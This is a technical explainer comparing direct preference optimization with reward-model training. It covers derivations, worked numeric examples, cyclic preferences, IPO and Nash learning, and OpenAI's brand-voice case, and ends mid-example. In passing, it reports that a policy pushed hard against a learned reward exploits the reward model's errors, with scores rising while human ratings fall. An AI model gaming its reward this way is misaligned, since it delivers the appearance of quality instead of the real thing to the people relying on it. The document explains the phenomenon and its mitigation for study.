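# When Direct Preference Optimization Is Preferable to a Reward Model

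## Preference comparisons, reward models and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as an alternative to two-stage training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In two-stage training, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on people's choices so that it can give any answer a single score. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that score well. DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains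 the language model directly on the same choices with a single loss function of the kind used to train classifiers.

Both methods address a problem left by pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text the way its many authors would have, mistakes included. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good assistant should recognise the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common programming errors but write like the rare careful programmer in its training data. The model can already produce both good and bad answers, but developers need a way to indicate which are which, and for most uses of language nobody has a formula for that.

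### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went, such as the score in an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) studied tasks that have no such number. An engineer who wants a robot to scramble an egg, for example, would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the engineer wanted. The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define as a reward.

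Text raises the same problem. Researchers have long evaluated summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgments of human labellers. When both summaries came from models trained to imitate human summaries, ROUGE agreed with the labellers on which was better about 57 percent of the time. When the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries, agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

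One of their examples shows the difficulty. A 20-year-old man writes a long Reddit post asking for tips for his first ever date, a trip to the beach with a girl the next day. His own summary mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach and his terror. A model that had only imitated such summaries mentioned a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asked what to bring. The model that had learned from comparisons mentioned the first ever date, the bicycle ride to the beach, the wish for tips and the nerves. All three summaries are short and accurate enough. Most readers will rank them quickly, but few could state a rule that would rank summaries of the next post as they would.

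People can judge answers by marking each one, say out of ten, or by comparing them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which first applied this kind of training to large pretrained language models, reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks. Comparisons were almost as useful as marks in tests on synthetic tasks. People could also write the ideal answer themselves, but that is slow, and for qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity there is no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that comparing two candidates is often much easier than composing an ideal one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two commercial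 models from the same prompt, and asks the audience which is better.

The answers to such questions are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. On pairs of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73 percent of the time and with their labellers 77 percent of the time. Any method that learns from comparisons therefore has to treat each one as uncertain evidence about quality.

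### Two-stage training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of two-stage training that later work followed. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

The reward-model approach and DPO both begin with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good responses to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and developers train the pretrained model to reproduce them. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a second copy becomes the policy, the model that further training changes. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning and here means the language model treated as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

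The model next writes several responses to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. This produces preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a labeller supplies many comparisons after reading a prompt once.

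To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and makes the chance that a person prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g), \qquad g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

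The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73.1 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88.1 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess Elo ratings, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. The model simplifies heavily by assuming that one number captures everything that matters about a response and, in its plain form, that all labellers share the same scores. It also implies that mistakes become extremely rare when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues rejected this implication and added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random.

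Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so the comparisons do not determine the scores' overall level. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the responses written by labellers averaged zero. DPO depends on this freedom, which looks like a nuisance in reward modelling.

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer, which would have produced probabilities for the next token, gives way to one that produces a single number. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising

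$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. This is ordinary binary classification: given two responses, predict which one the person picked.

In the second stage, the policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Maximising the score alone goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it saw in training. Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens as the pressure increases. At first the summaries improved, then human ratings fell while the predicted score went on rising, and in the end the score and the human ratings moved in opposite directions. The remedy is a penalty on distance from the reference model:

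$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further to raise the score.

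The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring responses. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, it helped define the task as well, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

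A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot maximise the reward model's score by differentiating it with respect to the policy's parameters, as in ordinary training. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and the process repeats with new responses. The reward model judges these responses in place of human labellers, so Ouyang and colleagues could run this stage on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

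### From the same objective to a direct loss

DPO starts from the penalised objective above. For a given reward, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which researchers knew well before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

The forward direction takes a few lines. For a given prompt, write $\ell_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the logarithm of its probability under the policy $\pi$ over its probability under the reference model. KL is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one average:

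$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\ell_\pi(y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then gathers everything except the policy into one product, $h(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{h(y)}\right].$$

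The product $h(y)$ is the reference probability of a response times a factor that grows with its reward. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert describes it as the reference "reweighted by reward". If $h(y)$ summed to 1 over all responses, $h$ would be a probability distribution, and the whole expression would be a KL divergence between the policy and $h$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy would equal $h$.

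The products do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total repairs that. Call the total $Z(x)$. The division changes the expression only by $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy and so has no effect on which policy is best. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

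To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and −1, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
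| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

Dividing each product by their sum, $Z = 1.733$, gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy gives A a much higher probability than the reference model did, but it still answers B about one time in six.

Always answering A would give the full reward of 1, but at a KL of 0.693, which leaves 0.307 after the penalty. The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 0.3 and no penalty. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.742 and a penalty of 0.192, which leaves 0.550, the most that any policy can get. Changing $\beta$ changes the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal probabilities are 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007, and at $\beta = 5$ they are 0.568, 0.279 and 0.152, close to the reference model's.

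Nobody can calculate the formula this way for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Ziegler and colleagues' style task used continuations of only 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which still allows more than $10^{112}$ different responses. Two-stage training therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimal policy step by step.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula instead, so that the reward stands on the left:

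$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\ell_{\pi^*}(y)$ is the log-ratio for the optimal policy.

The optimal policy and the reference model therefore determine the reward, apart from the term with $Z$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the example, $\log Z$ is 0.550, and adding it to the last column of the table gives back the rewards 1, 0 and −1.

At this point the indifference of the Bradley–Terry model to the level of the scores pays off. A comparison involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

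$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_2)\big).$$

The log-ratios for answers A and B differ by $0.450 - (-0.550) = 1$, which equals the gap between their rewards, so a labeller should choose A over B with probability 0.731. The calculation doesn't require $Z$. It uses only the probability that each of the two models assigns to each response, which a language model can compute in a single forward pass over that response.

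The last move is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to search for the parameters that make the labellers' choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the first stage, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward model's score. The word "direct" can mislead here. Readers often miss that DPO does learn a reward model, which is the policy itself, as Lambert stresses in the book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. This is why the paper by Rafailov and colleagues is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

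Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this special form can, in principle, express as much as a free-standing one. Two reward functions are equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that some policy can represent as an implicit reward. For the three answers, that member is 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. The result applies to policies that can represent any probability distribution over responses, which no network of finite size can do.

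### How the loss moves the policy

The margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all implicit rewards and margins are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.313. At a margin of −1, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, the loss is 1.313.

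To see what an update does, one differentiates. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model, being frozen, drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket on the right makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front of it is each pair's weight, which equals the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, gives to the choice the labeller did not make. The weight is 0.731 at a margin of −1, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.269 at a margin of 1, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a margin of 1 counts about half as much as a pair at 0.

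Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight, and found that the language model could degenerate. Training can push down the probability of a rejected response indefinitely, and the weight limits this by shrinking as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

It also explains how training on noisy labels recovers the true gap in reward. If 1,000 people compare answers A and B from the example and split as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, 731 choose A and 269 choose B. At a margin of 1 in favour of A, each of the 731 pairs pulls the margin up with weight 0.269, and each of the 269 pulls it down with weight 0.731. These pulls are equal, so the margin stays at 1, the true gap. A pair with a single label has no opposing pull. The pull on its margin weakens as the margin grows but never reaches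 zero, so the final margin depends on the other pairs, the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term, but it keeps the parameter $\beta$ from the KL penalty. To reach a margin of 1, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, this changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.22 relative to the reference model, a slight adjustment. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues tried both values, among others, in their sentiment experiment. A small $\beta$ thus lets the same preferences move the policy much further, just as a small penalty does in two-stage training. In two-stage training, however, PPO applies the penalty to each response the policy generates, and a developer can adjust the penalty during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did to reach a chosen KL. In DPO, the developer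 fixes $\beta$ at the start, and $\beta$ and the data together determine the solution that training moves towards.

To apply DPO, developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, collect preference pairs by sampling responses from it and asking people to choose between them, and minimise the DPO loss on those pairs with a frozen copy of the model as the reference. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to existing responses and generates no new ones. DPO is therefore an offline method, which learns from data fixed beforehand.

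Often the pairs come from a public dataset and another model wrote the responses. If that model is available, it serves as the reference model. If not, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, so that the reference model gives reasonable probabilities to text like that in the pairs. They report that DPO, run this way, matched or beat PPO on models of up to six billion parameters.

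DPO inherits both its objective and its assumptions from the reward-model approach. Liu and colleagues point out that it still assumes that each response has a single hidden score and that the Bradley–Terry model connects scores with choices. In DPO, however, the score is implicit in the policy, which is trained directly on the comparisons. Advocates of DPO claim that it suits tasks, especially in language, where people find a reward hard to define, because it learns from their comparisons without a separate reward. They also claim that it is simpler than two-stage training, because one classification loss replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues made this claim in 2023, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats it.

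## The argument from tasks whose quality is hard to define

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers who want to train its models further on their own data, recommends DPO when quality is subjective or can't be measured objectively, or when several answers would be valid and differ mainly in tone, style or clarity. Its examples include a company's brand voice, creative writing and code style. For tasks with measurable feedback, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces those that score well.

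OpenAI's later guide, *Model optimization*, lists medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages of case law as uses for reinforcement fine-tuning, provided that expert graders agree on the ideal output. It suggests DPO for producing summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone. OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so this advice is now useful mainly for its reasoning.

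Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gives similar advice. Its *Direct preference optimization (preview)* recommends the method where there is "no clear-cut correct answer", as does Muralidharan's (2024) *Announcing Public Preview of Direct Preference Optimization Capabilities with Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft adds the practical reason that many customers already have preference data from user logs, A/B tests or small labelling projects.

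Neither Microsoft page contains an experiment, and the sample data in both come from multiple-choice science questions. One question is why a park had more chipmunks in the year after its oaks produced extra acorns. The chosen response is that food sources increased, and the rejected one is that shady areas increased. An answer key could grade this without preference data. The sample only illustrates the file format, so it isn't evidence for or against the advice.

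Both companies offered customers only a few training methods. OpenAI has no option for fitting a reward model to a customer's preference pairs, so its guide compares DPO with training against a grader that the customer has to define. That comparison doesn't show whether DPO also beats a reward model learned from the same pairs, which depends on why the quality is hard to define. It may be that nobody can write a formula for it, that developers can learn only an inaccurate reward from comparisons, or that people's preferences don't fit any single score.

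### When nobody can write the reward by hand

Researchers turned to reward models because the quality of some tasks is hard to define. Christiano and colleagues needed one for the backflip, and Ziegler and colleagues for language. One of Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, which involved continuing passages from books in a positive tone, is close to the uses that OpenAI now suggests for DPO. The researchers trained one model against a ready-made definition of positive text, a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell good reviews from bad. They trained another against a reward model that had learned from 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the second model's continuations to the first's 77 percent of the time, and to the original model's 88 percent of the time. In a similar experiment on vivid physical description, they preferred the trained model's continuations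 to the original's 86 percent of the time. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference on either task. A reward model thus learned style from a modest number of judgments, and worked better than the ready-made definition.

DPO and reward models learn from the same comparisons, so the difficulty of writing a reward is a reason to collect preference pairs but doesn't favour either method. Arguments for DPO sometimes treat the decision to collect comparisons and the decision about how to use them as one. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) motivates DPO for robots partly by the difficulty of specifying reward functions for complex tasks. That difficulty explains why the paper uses comparisons, but its reason for skipping the learned reward is that the method is simpler to implement, which would apply equally to a task with an obvious reward.

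### When the learned reward is inaccurate

The case against learning a reward first is most explicit in research on robots. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies simulated robots that learn from recordings of earlier behaviour. A person watches two short recordings and picks one. The usual method then learns a reward for every moment of a recording, assuming that the person chose the recording with the higher total. But people may judge by one part of a recording and ignore the rest. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the learned reward failed to reproduce the structure of the true reward.

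"Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling" concludes that the reward is a needless and error-prone step. A model can learn to predict preferences directly because the labels are preferences, but nobody observes the reward. The paper's method measures the average distance between the actions in a recording and the actions the policy would have taken, and trains the policy to be closer to the preferred recording than to the rejected one. With 100 to 500 human labels per task, it matched or beat earlier methods. On control tasks with many dimensions, it beat methods that had access to the true reward.

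Other researchers removed the reward model in different ways. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) fits a Q function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, directly to the preferences. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which defines an action's score in terms of its log-probability under the best policy, much as DPO does for a whole response.

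These results are weaker evidence for DPO in language than they seem. An and colleagues had few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones, so they first trained a separate network to predict preferences from the labelled pairs, then used its predictions as labels for the rest. Errors in that network affect the policy just as errors in a reward model would. These methods also still use a single score. A Q function outputs a single number, and in the basic form of An and colleagues' loss, each recording's score is the negative of its distance from the policy. The scores of the two recordings being compared then enter a formula with the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

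In the robotics work, each label covers a whole recording, but the usual method needs a reward for each step within it. This difficulty is largely specific to robotics. A standard reward model for language gives one score to a complete response, which is also what the labeller judged.

Still, a reward model for language can be inaccurate, and DPO would be the better choice if it removed the source of the inaccuracy. It doesn't remove label noise, because it fits the same pairs with the same kind of loss. Vatsa and colleagues point out that flipped labels, disagreement between people and shifting criteria can lead plain DPO to overfit to conflicting comparisons. The more cautious loss they designed to address this kept performance high when 30 percent of the labels were corrupt.

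Two other sources of error would favour DPO. The reward model might represent people's preferences less accurately than the policy does, for instance because it is a smaller network. Or reinforcement learning might exploit the reward model's mistakes more than direct training exploits mistakes in the implicit reward. But the reward model might instead be more accurate than the policy, since a good reward may be easier to represent than a good policy. Liu and colleagues consider DPO most attractive when the policy can capture the structure of people's preferences, and an explicit reward model better when data are scarce. Theorists have begun to make the first condition precise.

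An imperfect reward model can even help. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where labellers always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite gap between the two scores, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response, however heavy the KL penalty is. A reward model that underestimates the gap can leave the KL penalty some effect.

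A small sample can easily make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. In two-stage training, developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap between the two responses' rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it. The risk is greatest when people disagree but each pair has only one or two labels, which is likely for tasks that depend on taste.

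### When no single score fits the preferences

Suppose a company asks many people to compare three replies to a customer, a short one (A), a warm one (B) and a detailed one (C). A fifth of the people rank them A, B, C, a fifth rank them B, C, A, and a fifth rank them C, A, B. The rest have no preference and choose at random. Then 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose B over C, and 60 percent choose C over A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though everyone who has a ranking is consistent.

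Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 percent preference requires a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ between two scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time, then A would have to score 0.405 above B, B 0.405 above C, and C 0.405 above A, which is impossible. If people compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance for every choice. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicted the true percentages, so a developer watching the loss would hardly notice the problem.

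DPO gives the same result. With 100 comparisons of each pair, all at the starting weight of 0.5, 60 of the comparisons with B raise the probability of A and 40 lower it, a net upward pull of 10 after weighting. The comparisons with C pull it down by the same amount. The pulls on B and C also cancel, so the policy stays at the reference model.

That outcome is defensible, since no reply is better than the other two overall. Uneven sampling causes a larger problem. Suppose the model writes warm replies most often, so that people compare A with B 300 times, B with C 300 times and C with A only 100 times, with the same percentages as before. The best-fitting scores are now 0.161 for A, 0 for B and −0.161 for C. Under these scores, 58 percent of people would choose A over C, but 60 percent actually choose C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of A relative to C by about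 25. Two-stage training and DPO give the same result, because DPO's implicit reward can take the same values as a separate reward model. The error comes from summarising each reply with one number that depends on how often people compared each pair.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the assumption of consistent ordering a decisive disadvantage of score-based models. How much this matters in practice depends on how often preferences form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, say that whether individual people's preferences contain cycles is a long-standing research question, and note that a group can produce them even if no individual does. OpenAI's 2025 guide asks customers to keep their pairs consistent, which rules out cycles. Its recommendation therefore covers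 subjective tasks on which the labels agree on an order, and a single learned score can handle those tasks too.

### Methods that drop the Bradley–Terry assumption

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the form of DPO but changes what the policy maximises. In their analysis, both DPO and two-stage training in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 98 to 98.7 percent is worth as much as raising it from 50 to 60 percent. IPO maximises the probability itself, with the same KL penalty:

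$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the comparisons. The optimal policy has the same formula as before, except that each response's average win rate against $\mu$ takes the place of the reward. IPO reaches it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right],$$

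where $\ell$ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Each pair pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, and overshooting the target raises the loss. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. If everyone prefers the same response, the gap settles at 5, so the odds change by a factor of about 148, whereas DPO has no finite stopping point. If 60 percent prefer it, the opposing labels bring the gap down to 1.

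*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as addressing both weaknesses of DPO, the questionable objective and the lost regularisation. Azar and colleagues' own evidence that IPO outperforms DPO comes from small artificial examples with a handful of possible actions.

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry formula but still gives each response one number. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows this by writing the average win rate as a reward function. In the cycle, the three replies therefore tie again when they are sampled evenly, and A again scores highest when 60 percent of the sampled replies are B and 20 percent each are A and C. The table compares the scores in the two cases, counting a reply matched against itself as a tie.

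| Reply | Bradley–Terry score, even sampling | Bradley–Terry score, mostly B | Average win rate, even sampling | Average win rate, mostly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.161 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | −0.161 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling and the reference model, so researchers can study the effect of sampling separately.

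Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a preference model, a network that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent all three 60 percent preferences at once, and with enough data its estimates don't depend on how often people compared each pair. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 60 percent of comparisons against one that always answers C, while a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent.

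They give an example with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If these groups make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, a reward model scores response 1 slightly highest, and a policy that maximises the score always gives it. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, the policy switches entirely to response 2. The equilibrium for the original population is 35 percent each for responses 1 and 2 and 30 percent for response 3, and it shifts gradually as the population changes. The contrast is sharpest without a KL penalty, because with one, nearly equal scores would move the policy only slightly from the reference model.

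The algorithm brings back much of what DPO removes. It generates one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the reference model. The preference model estimates which one people would prefer, and reinforcement learning uses this estimate as a reward. In a summarisation experiment judged by another language model, the best version beat a two-stage baseline in about 60 percent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches used different learned models, and that they meant the experiment to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior. They also note that IPO approximates the equilibrium when developers repeat it on fresh responses. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same two-player game to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

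Preferences that no single score can capture are therefore as much a reason to avoid plain DPO as to avoid reward models. IPO is as simple as DPO but solves only part of the problem, and the fuller solution needs a separate network and fresh responses.

### OpenAI's brand-voice example

In a worked example in its 2025 guide, OpenAI uses DPO to teach a model the upbeat, friendly voice of a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp. OpenAI calls this a good case for DPO because the answers have a preferred style but no objectively correct format.

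The guide uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, instead of people to generate the preferences. The model expands ten customer questions, such as when an order will arrive, to 500 and then answers each one twice. The guide instructs it to write the chosen response as an extremely energetic and friendly support agent, and to make the rejected response terse and factual, with no empathy or politeness. Of the 500 pairs, 400 are for training and the rest are for validation and testing. OpenAI trains GPT-4.1 mini on the training pairs for two passes, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, although it suggests about 1 as a starting point for most uses.

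To measure the result, OpenAI has a larger model, GPT-4.1, grade answers from 0 to 4 with a written rubric. A rude or unhelpful answer gets 0, a polite one without obvious enthusiasm gets 2, and one with a sign of enthusiasm, such as an emoji or an exclamation mark, gets 3. A 4 requires several such signs, clear empathy and proactive help. The average score rose from 2.525 before training to about 2.98 after.

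The rubric defines a reward. The grader uses it to score any answer automatically, and that score could be used in reinforcement learning. The instructions for the chosen responses also define this quality. By OpenAI's distinction, this task has measurable feedback. There was still a practical reason to use DPO here, since the platform's reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 mini is not one.

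A defender of DPO could reply that a rubric can be good enough to check a model and still be a poor target for training. Reinforcement learning against this one might teach a model to scatter emojis and exclamation marks, whereas DPO trains on whole answers and doesn't use the rubric. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test it by training a second model against the grader. It also didn't compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the friendly answers, or with giving the original model the instructions that produced them.

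## Theory: which method gives the better model, and under what conditions

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with two-stage training when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, which can happen because each is a network of finite size. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the scores behind people's choices, and a policy is misspecified if none reproduces the optimal policy for those scores.

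The analysis assumes that each response has a true reward and that people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so it doesn't cover cyclical preferences. It scores each trained policy on the KL-penalised objective that both methods share, calculated with the true reward. The first half also assumes that each method has unlimited comparisons and solves its training problem exactly. This favours two-stage training, because in practice PPO only approximates the best policy for a given reward model.

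### With unlimited comparisons

When the reward model and the policy network are both correctly specified, the two methods give equally good models. The reward model recovers the true reward, and reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for it. DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy, because that policy's implicit reward differs from the true reward only by a constant.

An example adapted from the paper's proofs shows what happens otherwise. A prompt has three possible replies. A and B each have a true reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0, so people choose C over A or B about six times in a million. The reference model gives each reply a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy splits its answers evenly between A and B and almost never gives C.

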